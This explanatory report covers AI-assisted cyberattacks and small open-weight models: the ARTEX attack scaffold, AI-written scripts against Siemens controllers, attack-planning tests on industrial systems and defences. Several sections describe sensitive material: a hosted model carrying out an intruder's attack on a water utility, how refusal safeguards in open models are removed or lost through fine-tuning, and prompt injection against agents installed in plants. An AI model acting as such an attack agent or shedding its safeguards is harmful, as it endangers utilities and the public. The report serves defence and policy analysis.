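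### Copies after the author withdrew the code

Autumn-27 took the GitHub project offline on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean attacks, and said there would be no further public versions or support. The developer denied any involvement in the attacks. By the time it went offline, the project had more than 12,000 forks, which are copies that other people can change and republish. Translations, a version called ScopeWeaver and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO still circulate. On 24 November, the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants.

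Two surveys of the internet found similar numbers of ARTEX control panels in early November. Check Point counted 1,608 live panels. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465. About 650 of the panels Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, and the other roughly 815 looked like separate installations.

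Security teams also use ARTEX for authorised tests, so neither count shows how many attackers use it. WorkOS, for example, began using it this way after it was breached. About a tenth of the machines in the Censys survey also ran at least one other program that Censys classes as a threat, but some of those programs are testing tools too. The counts also miss panels on private networks, so they could overestimate or underestimate criminal use.

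Nobody can withdraw a scaffold once people have copied it, but the provider of a hosted model can still block an attacker who connects the scaffold to it.

### More targets, familiar methods

On 30 November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", among which it includes ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. According to MeriTalk, the alert's main finding is that these tools let attackers work faster, pursue more organisations and try more ways into each one, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft likewise found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, and Google's researchers call the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective.

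CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but it has not said how many. An incident at an infrastructure company doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers reached its industrial controllers. The agency mostly recommends long-standing precautions such as prompt patching and stronger login checks, which would make sense if the attackers' techniques are familiar.

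Agents can use familiar techniques to reach new victims. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine a small organisation's forgotten websites and home-made software closely. The FBI similarly found ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. A modest success rate is most useful against such targets, because an attacker who can try hundreds of organisations doesn't need to succeed against any particular one.

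### Why there are so few cases with local models

The recent evidence is mostly about cheap hosted models in shared scaffolds. Besides ARTEX, Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign in Taiwan that used the same agent framework as the attacker Unit 42 described. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) reports that, according to the security firm TeamT5, these groups' attacks more than doubled after they adopted DeepSeek and other open models. The timing doesn't prove that the models caused the increase, and open-source models aren't necessarily small.

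Small models may simply be less capable. Models in ARTEX have to plan, interpret results and choose new approaches over days of work, and small models did badly at those tasks in the laboratory. But attackers don't seem to need much reliability, since the agents in Check Point's cases made obvious mistakes and still stole useful data. Qwen3.6-27B broke into Palisade's easy server in more than half of its runs, and some of the ARTEX victims had weaknesses about as simple. A published test of ARTEX with a range of local models would help settle whether small models are capable enough.

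Convenience may matter more, because an attacker who uses a hosted model doesn't have to buy or run any special hardware. The certificate operation averaged about 28,000 tokens a second over its 15 days, probably more than one workstation could handle, even if much of that was old context that the agents sent again. Some attackers don't pay for the service. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon observed a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to run models that searched for more keys.

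The count also depends on what investigators can see. Unit 42 could read its attacker's logs because the agent had accidentally put the attacker's home folder on the internet. A careful attacker with a local model might leave no such evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports the security company Flashpoint's finding that criminals run custom models without guardrails out of public view, and some of those could be small. But the databases that Check Point read would presumably have listed local models too, and DeepSeek Flash still came up most often, so limited visibility probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Those ten badly secured installations may not be typical, though.

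## Could such systems damage critical infrastructure?

A small model in a good scaffold could probably help an attacker reach a badly protected pump controller and switch something off, though there is no public evidence that one has. Wrecking equipment on purpose is harder, because the attacker has to understand the physical process as well as the computers. The AI-assisted attacks that came closest to industrial equipment used frontier models, or models that investigators have not named.

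### How a water works runs

A small waterworks might filter and disinfect river water, then pump it to a hilltop storage tank, from which it flows down to the town. Staff use the office network for email and billing. The pumps, valves and sensors are on a separate control network, which is an example of operational technology.

The control network contains programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) describes as small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, applies its program and switches equipment on or off. For example, it might start a pump when a tank is 60% full and stop it at 90%. Anyone who can change those two numbers, called setpoints, can change how the plant behaves without exploiting a software flaw.

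Operators monitor the plant through software known as SCADA, which collects readings from the controllers and passes commands back to them. Operators see only what this software displays, so an intruder who alters the display can hide a change in the process.

A well-designed plant also has safety systems that work independently of the ordinary controllers. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the software sends, and a hard-wired switch can stop an overheating pump. Staff can often open valves and run pumps by hand.

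Engineers try to keep the office and control networks apart, but managers want production figures on their office computers and suppliers want remote access for repairs. Each connection made for these purposes gives an attacker a possible way in.

### Intrusion, loss of service and physical damage

An intrusion means someone has unauthorized access, though the water may keep flowing normally. Loss of service means customers get too little water, or none, until staff restore the supply. Physical damage means a burst pipe, a flood or a ruined pump, which someone has to repair even after the attacker has gone.

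An attacker who stops the pumps doesn't cut off the town at once, because the tank still holds water:

hours of supply left = stored water ÷ hourly use

If the tank holds 4,000 cubic metres and the town uses 250 an hour, the supply lasts 16 hours. Staff who notice after three hours and start the pumps by hand can prevent any loss of service. If the tank holds only 500 cubic metres, it runs dry after two hours, an hour before staff notice.

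Attackers have already caused all three kinds of harm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), over about six months they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a British gas-turbine power plant for four days. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) presents these attacks as part of a trend in which AI makes such weaknesses easier to exploit. The attacks show that utilities are vulnerable, but Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of them to AI.

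### What an attack needs at each stage

| Stage | What the attacker needs | How a scaffolded small model could help | Process knowledge needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting in | An exposed device, weak password or known flaw | By breaking into easy targets, as in the laboratory tests | None |
| Finding the control network | A way to tell industrial systems from office ones | By checking machines against a list of industrial products (untested) | A little |
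| Crossing into it | A shared password or an existing connection | By trying known routes | A little |
| Understanding the equipment | Knowledge of what each controller does | By reading manuals, labels and configuration files | Considerable |
| Sending a command | Software that can communicate with the device | By writing scripts from public code | Little to send one, much more to choose a harmful one |
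| Causing lasting damage | A change that safety systems don't block and staff don't reverse in time | Little evidence that it could | Essential |

If a controller is connected directly to the internet, the attacker can skip the second and third stages. Switching off a pump then takes little more than access and a working command, so loss of service is much easier to cause than lasting damage.

An attacker can also cause harm by accident. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. The Virginia model tended to repeat failed commands, which was harmless on a practice machine but could crash an old controller.

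General scaffolds don't transfer well to the simplest industrial devices. ElZemity, Arief and colleagues (2026) point out in *APIOT* that earlier hacking agents worked on Linux and web systems, where they could use a command line and files. Many microcontrollers at the lowest level of a plant have neither, so an agent has to work directly with the fields of the messages the device accepts, and its scaffold needs different actions. If the model can't build that scaffold itself, someone who understands the equipment has to build it.

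### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were preparing to attack Siemens S7 controllers. According to the advisory, the attackers used internet-scanning services to find exposed controllers and then tried to get into them with AI-generated scripts. The scripts imitated legitimate monitoring tools and relied on known flaws, default or weak logins, and an open-source library that already handles communication with the controllers.

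The attackers most often targeted critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies report no disruption in any of these sectors, but say unauthorised access could cause accidents, equipment damage and downtime. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

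Some of that activity may have involved changing data as well as reading it, however. The advisory describes attackers reading from controllers to prepare for "future write operations", which would change values in a controller's memory, but its list of current techniques already includes writing. The agencies suggest that the writes could be tests or preparation for later attacks, though even a test can be dangerous if the controller is running a real pump.

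Attribution is also uncertain. According to TechInformed, an April advisory attributed attacks on other makes of controller to Iranian-affiliated groups, but the Siemens advisory does not name a culprit. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the intruders in some of the April attacks altered project files and the data on operators' screens.

The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial systems. They don't name the model or measure the reduction, but the claim is plausible because manuals and details of known flaws are public, the library handles the hardest part of the communication, and an attacker can buy a controller of the same type and test each script until it works. Small models do best on narrow tasks like this one, with reliable feedback, so a small coding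 model could probably write similar scripts. The advisory is not evidence that anyone has used a small model this way.

### A frontier model at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help with the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Claude, a hosted frontier model, did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models, which are also hosted, processed the stolen data.

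The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connects industrial equipment to office systems and allows monitoring and control through a web page. The attacker had not asked for industrial targets and showed no real knowledge of them, but Claude identified the server as a likely route to the control network. It then studied the supplier's documentation and ran a large automated password-guessing attack on the server. The attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

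Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) calls the password attack worthless but says that identifying the server was important. It contrasts the case with ZionSiphon, whose developers could not work out on their own which systems mattered. A model that recognises industrial equipment supplies some of that knowledge, but it may not be able to identify which change to a particular pump or valve would cause damage. The model used in Monterrey had no opportunity to try.

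A small model would probably recognise fewer industrial products because it has learned fewer facts. A scaffold could compensate by using ordinary code to check each machine against a list of product names. Whoever compiled the list would need to know about industrial systems, but an attacker using the scaffold wouldn't. Incalmo let cheap hosted models cross networks in the same way, and people freely share attack scaffolds such as ARTEX.

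The other advantage was speed. Claude used well-known techniques to write a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules, and revised it whenever something failed. Dragos says this reduced days or weeks of work to hours.

Dragos says that it has not seen AI agents compromise and disrupt infrastructure by themselves, and that current models add no new industrial attack techniques. It also argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that operators need to monitor their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion. At the Monterrey utility, a password that resisted guessing was enough to stop this attempt.

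### Attack plans in a simulator

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a test of how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Frenos did not name the models, and the published accounts do not give their sizes.

| Models | Plans judged successful |
| --- | --- |
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
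| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos gave each model information about the target, the attacker's starting access, the available actions and the objective. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence that would reach the objective. It therefore did not have to find the plant, get in or learn its layout, which are the steps where small models often failed in the network tests.

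Frenos's own researchers judged the plans by whether they would reach the objective in a simulator. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 2,520 complete plans but only 576 simulated runs, so the researchers probably did not simulate every plan separately. Some models left out necessary steps or assumed privileges they didn't have. A simulator catches such mistakes only if it represents the relevant part of the plant accurately.

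Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result. IT Brief Australia describes the company's product as a platform in which an AI agent attacks a simulated copy of a customer's network. Frenos withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

Different safeguards are an unlikely explanation for the gap in scores between commercial and open-weight models, although Yeni Şafak presents the gap as a sign of them. Commercial models usually refuse more requests, which would lower their scores. The best foreign open-weight model also beat three of the six frontier models, so the gap isn't simply between the two kinds of model.

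A model with a 36.2% success rate could still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If the attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one good plan 89% of the time, or 23% of the time for the model with a 5.2% success rate. In practice, a model probably fails repeatedly on the same difficult plans. Key4biz reports that Frenos separately measured the share of attack routes that a model solved at least once and the share of all attempts that succeeded.

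The attacker also has to know which of the five plans is good. Frenos had a simulator for that, but an attacker would usually have to try the plans on the real plant, where a wrong command might alert the operators.

Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, told Sabin that the setup was relatively simple and that a more capable scaffold could have given the models "more of an edge", but Frenos did not test this. The low open-weight scores may therefore underestimate what such models could do with a better scaffold. They are also the study's only evidence on downloadable models, and either model could be far too large for a workstation.

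### Attacks on industrial test networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven frontier models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on whole attacks rather than plans. The models attack a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps, and a simulated industrial control system, which takes seven.

Performance rose log-linearly with computing power, so each doubling added roughly the same amount to the score. AISI found no point at which extra computation stopped helping. The models tested were all frontier models, but if the same pattern holds for cheap ones, an attacker might make more progress simply by running a cheap model for longer. However, a score can keep rising without the model ever completing the attack.

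Open-weight models may catch up with some of this ability fairly quickly. In separate tests of narrower security tasks, AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, a hosted model released five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. AISI cautions that this narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps made by later frontier models. Matching those jumps with a small model would be harder still.

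Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells security services, tested frontier models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, working controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. The operators gave the models only the address ranges of the networks. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, and that in the last test one of them took control of the arm and moved it. The models paused for human approval before any physical action.

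*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports that, in one run, a model went from breaching the edge of the network to acting on the industrial part in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down or flagged their activity, but the models often found another route. In another test, a model edited the wrong version of an operator screen, detected that nothing had changed, and then found the right version and took over the display.

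The frontier models achieved these strong results mostly by using default passwords and the devices' normal commands. A small model can use a default password too, but in earlier tests the small models couldn't find another approach after a failure, which the Booz Allen models had to do repeatedly. To damage a factory with a robotic arm, a model would also have to work out which movements would cause damage.

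Expert help still made a large difference in another controller test. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt existing exploits to PLCs. They crashed devices and ran their own code on them, but this took a lot of guidance from the researchers and more than $500 in model use. TechRadar concludes that this makes such attacks impractical for criminals. The need for an expert is a better reason to think so than the cost, since at least one ARTEX operation cost more.

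Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have used Claude for defence in a similar way. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that they emulated attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant far faster than they could have without it. Again, experts directed the model, so the result is better evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it can replace them.

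### Agents installed inside plants

An operator may also install an agent in the plant to summarise alarms, search manuals, suggest maintenance or adjust pumps to save electricity. Small open-weight models are attractive for this work because they can run on a computer inside the control network, without a connection to an outside provider.

Like the mail-sorting agent, a local agent in a plant is still open to prompt injection, which could arrive in maintenance requests, supplier manuals or alarm messages. The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do:

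- An agent that only reads can mislead an operator with a false summary.
- An agent that suggests changes can cause harm if the operator approves a bad one.
- An agent that changes setpoints itself can cause harm before anyone has looked.

Ordinary mistakes matter as well. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so even if it gets 99.9% of them right, it makes more than one mistake a day on average. Most of those mistakes would be harmless in an office, but in a water treatment plant some would change how much water a pump moves or how much disinfectant goes into it.

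The controller can limit the damage by rejecting any value the model sends that is outside a fixed range. An engineer has to choose the range, and limits on single values may not be enough. Two settings that are acceptable individually can be unsafe together, and starting and stopping a large pump too often can wear it out even when each command is allowed.

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from other allied countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular job needs it, set up governance and testing, and maintain human oversight and fail-safe measures. An approval button alone is not enough oversight, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. An operator who can see an independent reading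 of the tank level is much better able to reject a bad suggestion than one who sees only the agent's explanation.

### Why small utilities are the most exposed

The main reason for alarm is how exposed the targets are. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, attackers hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, with signs of Iranian involvement. Other attackers have reached internet-connected gauges on fuel tanks, where they could switch off leak monitoring. An owner may not know that a controller is exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access.

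These weaknesses are slow to fix because operators can't always update or test a controller without interrupting the service it runs, and many have old equipment. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security company iCounter describes a water utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Cheap agents make neglected targets like this utility worth attacking.

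Physical plants give defenders protection that office networks don't have. An attacker who fully controls a pump still can't make it deliver more than it was built to. Mechanical relief valves open without computer control, a full tank gives staff time to respond, and staff who can turn a valve by hand can do so without first regaining control of the computers. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the particular plant to plan around these protections, and much of that knowledge may exist only on paper or in the heads of the people who work there.

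Some of that protection is weaker than it looks. The Siemens advisory lists safety versions among the targeted controllers, and a plant that uses one device for both control and protection could lose both together. False readings on the operators' screens can hide a problem until the hours of water stored in the tank run out. Some damage also takes almost no knowledge of the process, such as spoiling food by warming a freezer. Yeni Şafak mentions an incident in France in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires.

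The restraint argument is therefore strongest for deliberate destruction at a large, well-engineered plant and weakest for short interruptions at small ones. A small model with a suitable scaffold is more likely to contribute to short interruptions than to destruction, especially if attackers target many utilities at once. Running the pumps by hand works well at one site with staff on duty, but a contractor who looks after 30 small systems can't send someone to every pump station on the same night.

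## What reduces the risk once the models can be downloaded?

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or control how they use it. Developers can reduce the risk by testing a model before they release it, scaffold builders by limiting what their agents can do, and computer owners by making their machines harder to attack. Protecting computers probably helps most against small models, because it works whichever model the attacker runs.

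### Testing the worst case before release

How often a model refuses harmful requests reveals little about what attackers could do after retraining it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, before releasing the model. OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing and another to be as good as possible at hacking, then tested both. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

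The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with a command line and a web browser, but improved little. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the statistical uncertainty. No version beat o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged well below its threshold for high cyber risk.

Training the model to stop refusing couldn't help here, because the original model had never refused these tests. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in 4%. Most failures came from time wasted on slow commands, malformed tool calls, missed hints and promising approaches abandoned too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

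Scaffolds corrected several of these failures in the experiments with small models. Wallace and colleagues used only basic scaffolds, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones, including Incalmo, have improved performance elsewhere. They tried having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, which added at most four percentage points. That result is weak evidence about how much a scaffold like Incalmo would help, because Incalmo carries out the difficult steps for the model.

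The model would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of some open-source code could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

The tests covered only the larger of the two gpt-oss models. This makes sense for finding the worst case, but many more people have a computer that can run the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b.

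### Marginal and absolute risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm attackers could do with it beyond what they could already do with existing models. Its absolute risk is all the harm they could do with it, regardless of what other models are available. OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on the finding that the model added little marginal risk.

That finding is better supported for biology than for hacking. In the biology tests, the researchers compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but in the hacking tests they compared it only with o3. OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and close their accounts, so a somewhat weaker downloadable model could still be more useful to an attacker.

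Marginal risk can also stay low while absolute risk grows. If each of ten releases raises the success rate of some attack by three points over the best model already available, each looks harmless by itself, but together they raise it by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering both marginal and absolute risk. A fixed limit on absolute risk would account for the cumulative increase, but a developer who respects the limit achieves little if a competitor releases a similar model anyway.

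### What refusals conceal

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an open-weight model's apparent safety depends on refusals. They removed the safeguards from Llama and Qwen models of many sizes, using published methods that need little compute. They then tested whether the models would answer harmful questions about hacking and, separately, how much they knew about security.

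| Model | Answers harmful questions: as released | Safeguards removed | Security knowledge: as released | Safeguards removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 71% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% | 97% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 98% | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21% | 100% | 61% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 100% | 57% | 58% |

The safeguards had changed how often the models answered but left their knowledge intact. To estimate the danger, the researchers multiply the rate at which a model answers by its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the safeguards raises the result from 0.01 × 0.46, or about 0.005, to 0.98 × 0.46, or about 0.45. The researchers call this difference the safety gap, and it was generally wider for larger models because they contain more knowledge.

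The estimate is rough, and it makes the weakest models look more capable than they are. The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25. The test also measures only how well a model answers questions. A model that knows the right answer may still fail to carry out the attack, and a scaffold may supply knowledge that the model lacks.

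The smallest Qwen models were released with few safeguards, and the one with 0.5 billion parameters answered 73% of the harmful questions without any changes. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples raised the share of harmful questions it answered from 1% to 84%. A company that adapts a small model to its own work could remove the model's refusals without noticing.

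Dombrowski and colleagues also reviewed what large developers had published about their own tests. Meta and Alibaba appeared to have tested their models only with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests. OpenAI's worst-case study was therefore unusual in 2025.

### Testing for scaffolds that don't exist yet

A model's weights stay the same after release, but people keep building better scaffolds for it. A score from release day can therefore become too low within months. A more useful test would include:

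- versions of the model without refusals and with further training for attacks
- several scaffolds, at least one of which has attack components written by experts
- a fixed budget that the tester can spend on retries, as in the study of what an attacker can buy with eight GPU-hours
- separate tests of each stage of an attack, with all the earlier stages already completed
- new tests whenever a much better scaffold appears

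Testing each stage of an attack separately is the best way to estimate what future scaffolds might achieve. In Palisade's experiment, for example, Qwen3.6-27B's break-ins failed only when it couldn't get login details, so a scaffold that found them could raise its success rate considerably.

With enough help from a scaffold, any model might appear dangerous. Testers can check whether the scaffold is responsible by running it with a simple script in place of the model. If the script does as well, the danger comes from the scaffold, and withholding the model would achieve little.

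Testing a model after its release can still show defenders what to expect and inform the developer's decision about the next model, though it can't undo the release.

### Why training compute misses small models

Some laws single out models for close scrutiny based on the amount of computation used to train them. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. European Commission guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, to help identify general-purpose models. Developers of those models have lighter duties, some of which don't apply to open-source releases.

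A common approximation for the computation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 27 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives about 3.2 × 10²⁴, which is well above the lower figure but about a third of the systemic-risk figure. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only active parameters, so the total is smaller.

A better scaffold adds nothing to this total, and even retraining the model adds very little. One H100 processor can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the whole eight-hour budget in the attacker study comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three millionths of the systemic-risk threshold.

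The threshold does have advantages. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, the figure is hard to dispute, and the threshold picks out the largest models, where new abilities usually appear first. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, but someone has to discover those capabilities first.

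Regulators could instead measure what an attack costs. For example, a rule might apply to any downloadable model that can break into a set of test machines for less than a specified amount, once its refusals are removed and it is run in a standard scaffold. This would test the model, scaffold and price together, which is the combination that matters to an attacker.

Small models are hard to test because there are so many of them, since anyone can publish a retrained version. Testers could concentrate on the few original models that most others derive from. They could then screen the retrained versions with puzzles that take few resources to run, to find any that have become much better at hacking.

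### How much time defenders have

As long as an ability exists only in hosted models, their providers can watch for misuse and defenders can use the same models to fix weaknesses first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

The lag was greater on long attacks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short security tasks, but on AISI's 32-step corporate network it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence.

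The lower price of downloadable models partly offsets their lag. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so $85 would buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro. AISI did not test whether V4-Pro would get further with that many attempts.

Later measurements agree fairly well with AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly behind the newest hosted models. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits.

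Open-weight models have been closer to the frontier in general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models.

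All these estimates describe the best open-weight models, which are large. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a good gaming card. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single such card, using general benchmarks and data up to August 2025. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

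More recent figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also show a large gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on a general index, about 10 points below the top model. The best that fits on one graphics processor scored 40, about 23 points below. Mozilla promotes open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate how far behind they are.

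None of these figures measures hacking by models that run on consumer hardware. The lag for those models is probably longer than six months, because small models are particularly bad at long attacks. But it could shrink without a new model if someone builds a better scaffold for an existing one.

The delay helps defenders only if they use it. Few of the flaws that Mythos found were fixed in its first weeks, so a lead of a few months may be too short for many projects.

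### Limits built into the scaffold

Withdrawing an attack scaffold after publishing it achieves little, as the thousands of copies of ARTEX showed, so the initial choice of what to publish matters more. Incalmo's success depended on attack components written by experts, and researchers can publish results like these without releasing the components.

This may become less effective as models get better at writing scaffolds. But expert-written attack components will probably remain valuable for some time. When a model wrote its own rule checker for games, the games reported every illegal move, whereas an attack on a defended network often fails with no indication of why.

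The builder of a legitimate testing tool can also write code that restricts its agents to an approved list of targets. That would prevent accidents like the one at WorkOS, but a criminal with a copy of the code can delete the check. Limits in a scaffold mainly protect honest users from their own agents' mistakes and from outsiders who hijack those agents.

This second problem is the subject of advice that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, together with America's National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations that adopt agents to:

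- manage the risks of agents within their existing security procedures
- avoid giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems
- use several layers of defence, strong identity management and human oversight
- work out how someone might attack the agent, monitor it continuously and reassess its security regularly

Identity management can mean giving each agent its own account, so that the organisation can see which agent did what and close one account without disrupting everything else.

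Restricting an agent's access has the clearest experimental support. In the CapLite tests, fixed limits stopped every attack that the researchers counted, but left many tasks unfinished. An organisation can reduce the number of unfinished tasks by matching the limits to the possible harm. For example, an agent that can pay suppliers or adjust a pump needs stricter limits than one that sorts public documents.

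### Defences that work against any model

An attacker with a small local model still has to reach a machine, get into it and move from there to others. Most of the measures that make those steps harder are familiar.

| Measure | How it works | A case where it mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer exposed systems | Outsiders can't connect to the machine at all | Attackers used internet scans to find exposed Siemens controllers |
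| Prompt patching | Exploits for known flaws stop working | Incalmo used a library of known exploits |
| Phishing-resistant login | A physical key or passkey works only with the genuine site, so a stolen password isn't enough | The South Korean banks lacked a second login check |
| Segmentation | A captured machine can connect to only a few others | A faulty router setting let agents reach protected systems in Zero Energy |
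| Rehearsed response | Staff know what to disconnect and how to restore it | Some ARTEX intruders gained administrator access in under three hours |

These cases show where each measure would apply, but not how much it would help. Part of the reason to combine the measures is arithmetic. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Cutting one stage's success rate to 20% reduces the whole attack's success rate to 8%.

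Better attackers weaken some of these measures more than others. A model that can find new flaws gets around patching, but it still can't connect to a controller taken off the internet. Segmentation only helps if it works as designed, so the owner should check regularly that a machine on the office network can't reach the control network.

Security agencies have given this advice for years, and many organisations still haven't followed it. A water utility with one IT person can't do everything on the list, but it could start by disconnecting equipment that doesn't need to be online, which often costs little. Suppliers can help by shipping controllers without default passwords, which protects all their customers at once.

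### How detection limits retries

Much of a small model's success depends on trying again, and detection can stop it from doing so. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d, and that noticing one ends the attack. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is:

q ÷ (q + d − qd)

| Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Agent that succeeds 5% of the time | Agent that succeeds 50% of the time |
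| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 21% | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% |

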